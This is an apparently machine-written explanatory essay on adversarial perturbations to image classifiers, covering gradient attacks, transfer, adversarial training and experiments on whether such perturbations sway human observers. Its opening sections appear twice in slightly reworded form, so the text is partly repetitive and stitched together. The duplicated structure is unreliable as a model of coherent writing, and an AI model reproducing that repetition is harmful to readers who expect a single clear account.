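# Do adversarial perturbations reveal shared or alien concepts in humans and AI models?

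## What are adversarial perturbations, and how could they test for shared concepts?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, calculated to make a machine-learning model change its answer. The best-known cases involve photographs. For example, a neural network that correctly labels a picture of a bear may label it a truck after someone alters the pixels by amounts that most viewers would miss or attribute to the camera. Researchers have known of the effect since 2013 and still disagree about what it shows. Some take it as evidence that networks sort pictures by patterns foreign to people. Others hold that networks respond to real regularities in images, which people also register, but far more weakly. The dispute matters beyond vision because a model that learns human values from human judgments might match those judgments without having anything like the concepts behind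 them.

### How the attack works

An image classifier is a function from pixel values to class probabilities. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, so the input x is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The output is one probability for each class in a fixed list, such as 0.92 for "bear" and 0.03 for "dog". The classifier computes these probabilities through layers of arithmetic with millions of adjustable weights, written θ. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss L(θ, x, y), which is large when the classifier gives the correct label y a low probability. This constrains the classifier's outputs on the training pictures and, ideally, on similar pictures. But almost all points in the 150,528-dimensional input space resemble no photograph, and the training data contain none of them.

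Anyone who has the weights can compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises. In December 2013 Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used gradients to look for the smallest change that would produce a wrong answer of their choosing. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the problem was:

minimise ‖r‖₂ such that f(x + r) = t and every value of x + r lies between 0 and 1

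Here r is the change, f gives the most probable label, t is the wrong label that the attacker wants, and ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Their solver only approximated the answer, but it still found changes that made AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet photograph-recognition contest, label a series of pictures "ostrich". AlexNet had labelled all of them correctly before the change, including one of a school bus. The average distortion was 0.0065 per pixel value, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Random noise was much less effective. A network reading handwritten digits kept 51% accuracy under noise heavy enough to make the digits hard to read, although much smaller calculated changes reduced its accuracy to 0%.

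Most later work instead fixes the size of the change and searches for the most damaging change of that size. In an untargeted attack, the attacker looks for the change δ that maximises L(θ, x + δ, y), and any wrong answer counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker maximises the probability of one chosen wrong class.

The largest allowed size is the perturbation budget, ε, and what it permits depends on the norm used to measure size. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no single pixel value may change by more than ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, the budget limits the combined change across the whole image, as in the formula above, and the attacker can distribute that change anywhere. Changing all 150,528 values by 2/255 gives an ℓ2 size of about 3.04. The same budget would allow an attacker to switch nine values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone, which would look different. Neither norm comes from a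 theory of human vision. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used ℓ∞ as a stand-in for perceptual similarity and left better measures to future work.

The standard search procedure is projected gradient descent. The attacker starts from a random δ inside the budget, computes the gradient of the loss at x + δ, and moves every pixel value by a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss. If any value has now strayed more than ε from the original, the attacker pulls it back to the limit, and then repeats the whole cycle:

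δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L), between −ε and ε)

For a targeted attack, the steps move δ in the direction that lowers the loss for the target class. For an ℓ2 budget, the projection scales δ down to length ε. Mądry and colleagues restarted this search from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses were similar. They took this as a sign that gradient-based attacks would not do much better, though the search could still miss a rare perturbation with a higher loss.

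### Why many tiny changes add up

Suppose a much simpler classifier multiplies each of the 150,528 values by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for "truck" against "bear". Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 2/255, or about 0.0078. The attacker raises each value with a positive weight by ε and lowers each value with a negative weight by ε. Each change adds only 0.0078 × 0.01, or about 0.00008, to the score, but all 150,528 changes together add about 11.8. If the score is a log-odds, as in logistic regression, this multiplies the odds of "truck" by more than 100,000.

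Suppose the attacker instead flips a coin for the direction of each change. Most of the contributions cancel. The expected shift is zero, and its typical size is 0.0078 × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.03, which changes the odds by about 3%. The random perturbation and the one matched to the signs of the weights change every pixel value by the same amount, and both look like the same faint static unless those signs form a visible pattern. In general, with n inputs and weights of average size m, the matched shift is ε·m·n and the random one is about ε·m·√n.

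In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) based their explanation of adversarial examples on this arithmetic, whereas earlier guesses had blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. They argued that engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because those are easy to train, so close to any given picture the network behaves much like the simple classifier above. If so, a single step should be enough to fool it, without any search. They moved every pixel by the full ε in the direction of the gradient's sign (the "fast gradient sign method"), and a network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The ε of 0.25 was large, but the digits are almost pure black and white and people still read them easily.

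The method's success is weaker evidence for the linear explanation than it looks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test, which counts the linear pieces of a network's function between a picture and its perturbed version. If the network were strictly linear over that step, both pictures would lie on the same piece. They did not, and there were more pieces along the gradient-sign direction than along random ones. The point about small aligned contributions may well still hold, because a function can climb steadily across many pieces, but the network is not linear over the whole step. Rival explanations, such as a reliance on patterns that predict the label but are easily disrupted, don't require that linearity.

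### Transfer and defence

An attacker can often fool a network without having its weights. Szegedy and colleagues found that perturbations computed for one network frequently fooled others that had a different architecture or were trained on non-overlapping data. This is called transfer. The networks also tend to agree on the wrong answer. When Goodfellow and colleagues tested images perturbed to fool a deep network on a shallow, nearly linear one, the shallow network chose the same wrong digit in 84.6% of the cases where both erred. Attackers can make transfer more likely by optimising against several models at once, because a change that fools five networks is more likely to fool a sixth.

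Nobody can compute the gradient of a brain, so a perturbation meant to fool people has to be computed on models and then transferred. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, therefore treated human observers as another model whose internals they could not access. Transfer among networks does not show that perturbations will also transfer to people, because networks trained on similar photographs by similar methods could share quirks that people lack.

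The main defence is adversarial training, in which the network trains on perturbed pictures with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this with their one-step attack and brought the error on perturbed digits down from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left it at 86% to 90%, as the coin-flip calculation would suggest. Mądry and colleagues then found that with larger budgets a network can overfit to one-step attacks and remain defenceless against the repeated procedure. They posed the general problem as a contest between two optimisers:

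choose θ to minimise the average, over pictures x with labels y, of [the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ within the budget]

The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is training. In practice, one runs the attack on each batch of pictures and updates the weights using the altered pictures.

Defences are usually scored by robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can try every perturbation, so published figures are upper bounds that a stronger attack could lower. In 2017, the network of Mądry and colleagues correctly labelled 87.3% of clean pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and 45.8% under attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The best figures from the public RobustBench leaderboard listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) are 75.28% on CIFAR-10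 at the same budget and 62.12% on ImageNet at 4/255. The ImageNet network labels 78.80% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 91% for the best undefended model. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes successful attacks on current systems that take both pictures and text.

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues computed perturbations for an ordinarily trained network with the same architecture and training images as their robust network. The robust network still classified 86.0% of the perturbed images correctly, only slightly below its accuracy on unperturbed images. So if perturbations made for ordinary networks barely change how people classify images, people could have different concepts from those networks, but they could also be like a robust network.

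Measuring robust accuracy this way also assumes that a change within the budget never alters what the picture shows. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) question this in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They projected that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90% however large the networks and datasets became. From a small study with people, they estimated that human accuracy on the attacked pictures also levels off near 90%, because roughly a tenth of the pictures no longer fit their original label. For example, a change within 8/255 can make a 32-pixel-wide picture of a horse stop looking like a horse, and a person would not consider it a mistake if the network then dropped the label "horse".

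### What "sharing a concept" could mean

Elsayed and colleagues define adversarial examples by the attacker's aim of causing a mistake, and count as a mistake any departure from the label that people gave the clean picture. They warn against defining the examples as pictures that fool machines and not people, since that would settle by definition whether people are susceptible. Their definition leaves that question open, but it doesn't specify which human response would count as having the same concept as the model, and there are at least four candidates.

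The most obvious sense of a shared concept is having the same category boundaries, so that people and the network accept exactly the same inputs as dogs. Agreement on photographs isn't enough to show this, because the boundary also divides inputs that no camera would produce. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random static to a digit classifier, it gave some digit a probability above one half 98% of the time. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, formalize the comparison by defining a network's version of a concept as the set of all inputs to which it assigns the class with high confidence (for ordinary classifiers, a probability above 0.9). They then estimate how many independent directions that set extends in. For CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures to captions, they found about 135,000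 of the 150,528 possible directions, compared with about 20 for natural photographs of one category.

That is the strongest recent statement of the view that adversarial perturbations reveal alien concepts. I would not rely on the exact ratio, because the two numbers describe different kinds of set.

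## What are adversarial perturbations, and how could they test for shared concepts?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, calculated to make a machine-learning model change its answer. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph. For example, someone slightly alters the pixels in a picture of a bear, and a neural network that had labelled the picture correctly now labels it a truck. Most viewers would miss the change or attribute it to the camera. Researchers have known of the effect since 2013 and still disagree about what it shows. Some take it as evidence that networks sort pictures by patterns foreign to people. Others hold that networks respond to real regularities in images, which people also register, but much more weakly. The dispute matters beyond vision because a model that learns human values from human judgments might match those judgments without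 having anything like the concepts behind them.

### How the attack works

An image classifier is a function from pixel values to class probabilities. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high has red, green and blue values at each pixel, so the input x is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The output is one probability for each class in a fixed list, for example 0.92 for "bear" and 0.03 for "dog". The classifier computes these probabilities through layers of arithmetic with millions of adjustable weights, written θ. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss L(θ, x, y), which is large when the classifier gives the correct label y a low probability. This largely determines the function's output on the training pictures and, if it goes well, on similar pictures. But almost all of the 150,528-dimensional input space consists of inputs that look nothing like a photograph, and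 the training data contain none of those.

Anyone who has the weights can compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises. In December 2013 Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used gradients to look for the smallest change that would produce a wrong answer of their choosing. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the problem was:

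minimise ‖r‖₂ such that f(x + r) = t and every value of x + r lies between 0 and 1

Here r is the change, f gives the most probable label, t is the wrong label that the attacker wants, and ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Their solver only approximated the answer, but the resulting changes still made AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet photo-recognition contest, label a series of pictures "ostrich", including a school bus, that it had previously labelled correctly. The average distortion was 0.0065 per pixel value, less than two of the 255 steps in which an ordinary image file records brightness. Random noise was much less effective. A network still had 51% accuracy on handwritten digits with enough noise to make them hard to read, but 0% on digits with much smaller calculated changes.

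Most later work instead fixes the size of the change and searches for the most damaging change of that size. In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer will do, so the attacker looks for the change δ that maximises the loss L(θ, x + δ, y). In a targeted attack, the attacker maximises the probability of one chosen wrong class.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest size a perturbation may have under a chosen norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, ε limits the combined change, calculated with the formula above, and the attacker can distribute it across the image in any way. Changing all 150,528 values by 2/255 uses an ℓ2 budget of about 3.04. Switching nine values from 0 to 1 and leaving the rest alone fits within the same budget but looks very different. Neither norm comes from a theory of human vision. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017),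 in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used ℓ∞ as a stand-in for perceptual similarity and left better measures to future work.

The standard search procedure is projected gradient descent. The attacker starts from a random δ inside the budget, computes the gradient of the loss at x + δ, and moves every pixel value by a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss. If any value has now strayed more than ε from the original, the attacker pulls it back to the limit, and then repeats the whole cycle:

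δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L), between −ε and ε)

In a targeted attack, each step aims to lower the loss for the target class. For an ℓ2 budget, the projection scales δ down to length ε. Mądry and colleagues restarted this search from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses were similar. They took this as a sign that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, though it doesn't rule out a rare perturbation with a higher loss that the search never reaches.

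### Why many tiny changes add up

A much simpler classifier might multiply each of the 150,528 values by a weight and add up the results to get a score for "truck" against "bear". Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 2/255, or about 0.0078. The attacker raises each value with a positive weight by ε and lowers each value with a negative weight by ε. Each change adds only 0.0078 × 0.01 to the score, but all 150,528 changes together add about 11.8. If the score is a log-odds, as in logistic regression, the odds of "truck" increase more than 100,000-fold.

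Suppose the attacker instead flips a coin to choose the direction of each change. Most of the contributions then cancel. The expected shift is zero, and its typical size is 0.0078 × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.03, which changes the odds by about 3%. Both perturbations change every pixel value by the same amount, and they look like the same faint static unless the signs of the weights happen to form a visible pattern. In general, with n inputs, weights of average size m and changes of size ε, the shift is ε·m·n when the changes match the signs of the weights and about ε·m·√n when their directions are random.

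Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the matched case to explain adversarial examples in general. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are nearly linear, whereas earlier guesses had blamed their extreme non-linearity. Engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because those are easy to train, so close to any given picture a network behaves much like the simple classifier above. If so, a single step should be enough to fool it, without any search. To test this, they moved every pixel by the full ε in the direction of the gradient's sign (the "fast gradient sign method"), and a network for handwritten digits mislabelled 89.4% of the results, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The ε was large, at 0.25, but the digits are almost pure black and white and people still read them easily.

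The method's success is weaker evidence for the explanation than it looks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation directly by examining the linear pieces that a network's function passes through between a picture and its perturbed version. If the explanation were strictly true, both would lie on the same piece. They did not, and the function was more non-linear along the gradient-sign direction than along a random one. This contradicts the premise that the network is linear over the whole step, though the point about small aligned contributions may well hold, because a function can climb steadily across many pieces. Rival explanations, such as a reliance on patterns that predict the label but are easily disrupted, don't need that premise.

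### Transfer and defence

An attacker often doesn't need the model's weights, although the attacks described so far use them. Szegedy and colleagues found that perturbations computed for one network frequently fooled others with a different architecture or with training data that did not overlap. This effect, called transfer, makes it possible to attack a model without being able to inspect it. The models also tend to give the same wrong answer. When Goodfellow and colleagues computed perturbations for a deep network and gave the perturbed images to a simple linear classifier, it chose the same wrong digit as the network in 84.6% of the cases where both erred.

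Nobody can compute the gradient of a brain, so perturbations meant to fool people have to be designed on models and then transferred. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, therefore treated human observers as another model whose internals they couldn't access. They optimised perturbations against ten networks at once, since a change that fools several models is more likely to fool a new one. Transfer among networks doesn't guarantee transfer to people, because networks trained on similar photographs by similar methods could share quirks that people lack.

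The main defence is adversarial training, in which the network trains on perturbed pictures with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this with their one-step attack and brought the error on perturbed digits down from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left it between 86% and 91%, as the coin-flip calculation would suggest. Mądry and colleagues then found that with larger budgets a network can overfit to one-step attacks and remain defenceless against the repeated procedure. They posed the general problem as a min-max:

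choose θ to minimise the average, over pictures x with labels y, of [the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ within the budget]

In practice, one runs the attack on each batch of pictures (the inner maximum), then trains the model by updating its weights on the altered pictures (the outer minimum).

The usual score for a defence is robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can try every perturbation, so published figures are upper bounds that a stronger attack could lower. In 2017 the network from Mądry's group correctly labelled 87.3% of clean pictures in CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and 45.8% under attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The best RobustBench leaderboard figures listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) are 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at the same budget and 62.12% on ImageNet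 at 4/255. That ImageNet network labels 78.80% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 91% for the best undefended model. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) also describes effective attacks on current systems that take both pictures and text.

In another 2017 test, Mądry and colleagues computed perturbations for an ordinarily trained copy of their robust network. Although the two networks had the same architecture and training pictures, the robust one still scored 86.0% on the perturbed pictures, hardly below its accuracy on unperturbed pictures. So if perturbations made for ordinary networks barely affect people's judgments, this could mean that people have different concepts, or only that people are robust.

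Robust accuracy also rests on the assumption that a change within the budget never alters what the picture shows. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) give reason to doubt this in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They projected that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90% however large the networks and datasets became. In a small study with people, they then estimated that human accuracy on attacked pictures also levels off near 90%, because roughly a tenth of the pictures no longer fit their original label. A change within 8/255 can make a horse in a 32-pixel-wide picture stop looking like a horse. A person would not consider it a mistake for the network to drop the label "horse" in that case.

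### What "sharing a concept" could mean

Elsayed and colleagues define adversarial examples as pictures that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, where a mistake is any departure from the label that people gave the clean picture. They warn against defining adversarial examples as pictures that fool machines and not people, since that would settle by definition whether people are susceptible. Their definition leaves open how people will respond, but it doesn't specify which response would count as having the same concept as the model, and there are at least four candidates.

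The most obvious way for a network and people to share a concept is to have the same category boundaries, so that they accept exactly the same inputs as dogs, for example. Agreement on photographs is far from enough to establish this, because the categories also have boundaries among inputs that no camera would produce. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random static to a digit classifier, and for 98% of them it gave some digit a probability above one half. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) formalize the comparison by defining a network's version of a concept as the set of all inputs to which it assigns the class with high confidence (for ordinary classifiers, a probability above 0.9). They then estimate how many independent directions that set extends in. For CLIP, a model that matches pictures to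 captions, they found about 135,000 of the 150,528 possible directions, compared with about 20 for natural photographs of one category.

That is the strongest recent statement of the alien reading, though the two numbers are for different kinds of set. The network's set includes every image it accepts, even those that began as static, whereas the human set contains only photographs and leaves out images with a good deal of added grain in which people would still recognise a bedroom. The images that CLIP accepted as bedrooms looked like noise, so the mismatch is real, but its size is less certain than the figures suggest.

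Sensitivity to the same changes is a weaker requirement. If a change raises the network's probability of "truck", it should also make people at least slightly more inclined to answer "truck", even if they still answer "bear". Two systems can meet this condition and still put their boundaries in different places, because they weigh the same evidence differently.

If people and a network share a concept, changes that don't affect people's judgments also shouldn't affect the network's, and vice versa. A perturbation that changes the network's classification but has no effect on people violates this. People can be affected by a change they don't notice, however, so it takes an experiment to establish that a perturbation has no effect on them.

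Finally, two systems might make the same similarity judgments, which sorting things into the same classes doesn't guarantee. Two systems could sort animals identically while one treats a whale as close to a cow and the other treats it as close to a shark. In 2014 many researchers used distances between a network's internal responses to approximate how different two pictures look. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that this cannot be right in general if the network puts pictures with no visible difference in different classes, and they concluded that such classifiers "are not learning the true underlying concepts". That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because systems that don't share indifference or similarity judgments can still share a good deal of sensitivity.

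### What each reading predicts for human observers

On either reading, someone with time to look at the perturbed bear will say "bear". *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes such a picture as carrying a predominant signal, the bear, and a subordinate one, the perturbation. The perturbation determines a network's answer, but the bear is so strong a signal for people that asking them what they see doesn't show whether the perturbation affects them at all. Experimenters therefore need a question that people can't answer from the bear alone. For example, they can show two versions of the same picture, one perturbed towards "truck" and one towards "clock", and ask which looks more like a truck.

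If the concepts are alien, people should choose the truck version half the time, and the perturbation should affect them no more than its mirror image, which has the same size but no longer lines up with the picture. If the concepts are shared, they should choose it more than half the time, by a margin that grows with ε, and the mirrored perturbation should have less effect.

Neither result would be conclusive. Human vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, so fine detail that a network uses at the edge of a picture may never reach the brain. A null result could therefore reflect the limits of the eye rather than a difference in concepts. Psychologists call this the difference between performance and competence. A bias towards "truck" would establish shared sensitivity, but the category boundaries would still differ, because the network would classify the bear as a truck and people would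 not.

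## Do perturbations made for ordinary networks change what people see?

These perturbations do change what people see, but only slightly, and so far only in experiments that make people choose between given answers. When each pixel value changes by at most two of the 255 brightness steps, people's choices lean towards the attacker's target class by about two percentage points. Larger changes can have larger effects, but they make it harder to tell whether people are responding to the same thing as the network or just seeing the picture less well.

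### Brief displays and large perturbations

Elsayed and colleagues ran the first careful test in 2018. They optimised their perturbations against ten convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters and combine the results over many layers. They placed a simulated retina in front of the networks to keep the attack from relying on detail that the eye would lose. The retina blurs the picture more towards the edges of vision, and they set the amount of blur from measurements of macaque vision and the distance between viewer and screen.

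The pictures came from three pairs of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. The attack looked for perturbations that made the networks classify each cat as a dog and each dog as a cat. It could change each pixel value by at most 32 out of 255 (the ℓ∞ limit). Changes of this size are easy to notice on a screen, but people with time to look can generally still name the right animal. The 38 participants saw each picture for only 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast random patterns of 20 milliseconds each. They classified the picture by pressing one of two buttons.

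The short display served two purposes. It makes people err even on clean pictures, so a small effect shows up as a change in the error rate. It also leaves the brain less time to send signals back from later visual areas to earlier ones. These networks have no such feedback, so a short display should make human vision more like theirs. The second reason now looks doubtful. In *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026) examined which individual pictures are hard for people and for networks, and concluded that the mismatch arises early in human vision rather than only in its later stages.

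Any heavy pattern laid over a picture might cause mistakes, so Elsayed and colleagues also showed each picture with its perturbation turned upside down. Against two networks not used to make the perturbations, the upright version succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped version changed the networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of pictures. People also made more errors with the upright version. Veerabadran and colleagues later reanalysed these data (their Experiment 1) and estimated the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The effect was clear for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes. Accuracy was lower with the upright perturbation in only 61 of 91 cases, counting each participant once for every pair of classes they saw.

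A higher error rate could still mean only that the perturbation made the cat harder to recognise, without making it look more like a dog. Elsayed and colleagues tested this by including trials in which neither answer was right. For example, they perturbed a picture of an aeroplane towards "dog", with a slightly larger budget of 40, and asked participants whether it was a cat or a dog. People chose the targeted class more than half the time in all three pairs, and the effect was strongest for spiders and snakes. So the perturbation influenced which wrong answer people gave, which damage to the picture alone would not explain.

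Damage probably accounts for some of the extra errors, though. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog test with 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with upright perturbations and 8.9% with flipped ones. They acknowledged that the upright perturbations may have hidden the parts of the picture that distinguish a cat from a dog. A perturbation that lines up with the animal can hide these parts better than a flipped one, so flipping does not fully control for damage at this perturbation size.

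### Small perturbations and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues therefore switched to budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps and let people look for as long as they liked. In Experiments 2 to 4, each participant saw two versions of the same picture side by side and picked the one that looked more like a named class.

In Experiment 2, 389 people compared two versions of an image and chose which looked more like its true class. For a picture of a cat, one version had a perturbation that raised the networks' probability of "cat", and the other had one that lowered it. This is a natural question, and perturbations of these sizes hide very little of the picture. However, an attack might make a cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the picture, or less cat-like by blurring it.

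Experiment 3, with 396 people, controlled for sharpening and blurring. It used two versions of a picture that showed something other than the named class. One had a perturbation towards that class, and the other had the same perturbation mirrored left to right, so both perturbations had the same strength and the same mix of coarse and fine detail. Mirroring the perturbation is a stricter control than turning it upside down, because the left and right halves of a photograph tend to resemble each other more than the top and bottom do. A separate check found that the unmirrored versions looked more distorted, but that this didn't explain people's choices.

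Experiment 4, with 389 people, controlled for a preference for sharper or more distorted images. People saw two versions of the same image, such as an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials they picked the more cat-like version, and in others the more truck-like one. Someone who always picked the sharper or more distorted version would give the same answer to both questions and score 50% overall. However, people may interpret such an odd question in different ways.

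In all three experiments, people favoured the version that the networks favoured. They did so for every class tested, and the effect grew with the perturbation budget, ε. Averaged over the four budgets, people chose that version 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance in Experiment 2 and 5 to 7 points more often in the other two. In Experiment 4 at ε = 2, where chance was 50%, people made the predicted choice on about 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that had not been used to make the images.

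Each participant judged 96 pairs, plus eight easy ones meant to catch people who weren't paying attention. If a quarter of the 96 were at ε = 2, then 52% means an average of 12.5 predicted choices out of 24, instead of the 12 expected by chance. That difference is too small to detect in one person. But 389 people make about 9,300 such choices, and chance would typically shift the overall percentage by only about half a point, so a two-point lean is unlikely to be an accident. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) reported in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily, which fits an effect this small.

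The result comes from perturbations that were unusually likely to transfer. Veerabadran and colleagues optimised them against six networks at once and made them survive rotation, rescaling and shifting, so that they would still work on different screens and at different viewing distances. An attack on a single network doesn't require any of this. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues informally examined one cat picture and noticed that the perturbed version looked less like a dog to them when they used fewer networks. They also suspected that the simulated retina was important, but the later experiments found no reliably strong benefit from it.

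### Why attention-based networks made more effective images

Experiment 5 compared convolutional networks with attention-based networks, or vision transformers. Each early layer of a convolutional network combines only nearby pixels. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches, and every layer combines information from all of them, with weights that depend on the picture. Veerabadran and colleagues trained both on the same data, and the two reached nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet (86.3% for the convolutional model and 86.6% for the attention-based one).

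In Experiment 4, run separately with each kind of network, people made the predicted choice on 51.5% of trials for the convolutional images and 52.5% for the attention-based ones, a difference that could be chance. Experiment 5 compared the two directly by showing each of its 396 participants two versions of a picture, both perturbed towards the same class at ε = 16, one by each kind of network. People preferred the attention-based version by 10 to 13 percentage points.

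The proposed explanation is that the attention-based perturbations contain more edges and follow the picture's existing contours. People recognise objects largely by their outlines, so changing a contour should affect them more than scattering the same amount of change over a surface. An automatic edge detector found more edges in the attention-based perturbations, and people tended to prefer whichever version had the stronger edges. The attention-based model also relied somewhat more on shape than the convolutional one.

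However, that correlation was only 0.16, so edge strength accounts for less than 3% of the variation in people's preferences, and Veerabadran and colleagues did not test the effect of adding or removing edges. Unlike Experiment 4, Experiment 5 also doesn't rule out that people simply preferred the picture with more visible structure, whatever the question, because both versions were aimed at the same class.

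Comparing convolutional and attention-based networks is more useful as evidence about where the human bias comes from. Convolutional networks take their basic layout from the primate visual system, while attention-based networks come from language processing. If people responded to these perturbations because the networks are built like brains, images perturbed using convolutional networks should have biased people more. They didn't, and Veerabadran and colleagues concluded that people and networks are both sensitive to the same subtle regularities in natural pictures.

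### Guessing the machine's label

A separate dispute concerns images that people can plainly see but can't make sense of. Some are "fooling images", which don't start from a photograph. Earlier researchers evolved abstract patterns until a network confidently gave each one a label such as "bagel" or "baseball", and called some of the patterns "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this claim by telling participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asking them to guess the answers.

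They ran eight experiments, generally with about 200 people each, and reported the share of people who matched the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, went back to the same data and calculated how often the average person matched it. The two measures give very different impressions:

| What people saw and chose between | People above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by chance |
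|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling image: machine's label or a random other | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling image: machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling image: guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling image: "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| A label: which of eight images of coloured static fits it | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Perturbed digit: which other digit the machine saw | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
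| Photograph with a noisy patch in one corner | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Rendered object with an altered surface | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

With 48 labels, a person who guesses at random will match the machine on about one picture in 48. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, along with half of those who had exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that, by this measure, about 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing. The 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the machine on an average of about five pictures out of 48, and none matched it on half or more. Agreement was also concentrated in certain pictures. One that the machine labelled a chain-link fence looks like a chain-link fence, but on 21 of the 48 pictures agreement was at or below chance.

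Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using a coarse feature, such as a colour or a curve, to rule out labels. They tested this in their Experiment 1 by changing the wrong answers (the foils). With random foils, people matched the network's label on 49.8% of ten pictures, where chance was 25%. Another group had foils chosen to share the picture's visible feature, and agreement fell to 28.5%. For example, the network had labelled a fluorescent orange curve "volcano", and the foils for that picture were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The network's thousand possible labels included all of these foils, and it was still more than 99% confident in its answer.

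Experiment 2 instead compared different fooling images from the same class. For each class, a separate group of 100 people had picked the images most and least like the class from a set of five. People agreed with the network well above chance on the most similar images and below chance on the least similar, although the network was equally confident about both. If people and the network had the same concept of a penguin, people should have agreed with the network about equally often on both "penguin" images.

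In Experiments 3 and 4, Dujmović and colleagues looked for images on which people and networks don't agree at all. In Experiment 3, people chose from ten possible answers. They matched the network on about 26% of images made for a network trained on photographs, but were close to chance on images made for a network trained on handwritten digits. For Experiment 4, the researchers generated new static-like images to fool two networks trained on photographs, and asked people which of three images belonged to a named class. People performed at chance overall and did not do reliably better on any single image.

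Agreement among networks is a poor guide to agreement with people. Experiment 5 used 20 images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. People chose the networks' label more often than chance when the foils were random, but less often than chance when the foils shared the visible features. In that second condition, two networks picked at random gave the same label more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time. *SCOOTER* (2025) reports related evidence for attacks that have no fixed limit on pixel changes. For most of the attacks tested, the number of other networks an image fooled was unrelated to how easily people could tell it had been altered.

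Firestone reviewed an earlier draft of the critique by Dujmović and colleagues, and the journal published his signed review alongside their article. He argued that he and Zhou had set out to refute the description "totally unrecognizable", and that above-chance agreement was enough for that. He compared the description to calling a diet totally ineffective when 95% of dieters lose some weight, which would be wrong even if most lost only a pound. Dujmović and colleagues accepted this point in their reply, but noted that the 2019 paper had made stronger claims, describing "surprisingly universal agreement" and suggesting that the images share "core visual features" with the objects they are mistaken for. The critics have the better case against those stronger claims, because average agreement is modest and most of it can disappear with different foils.

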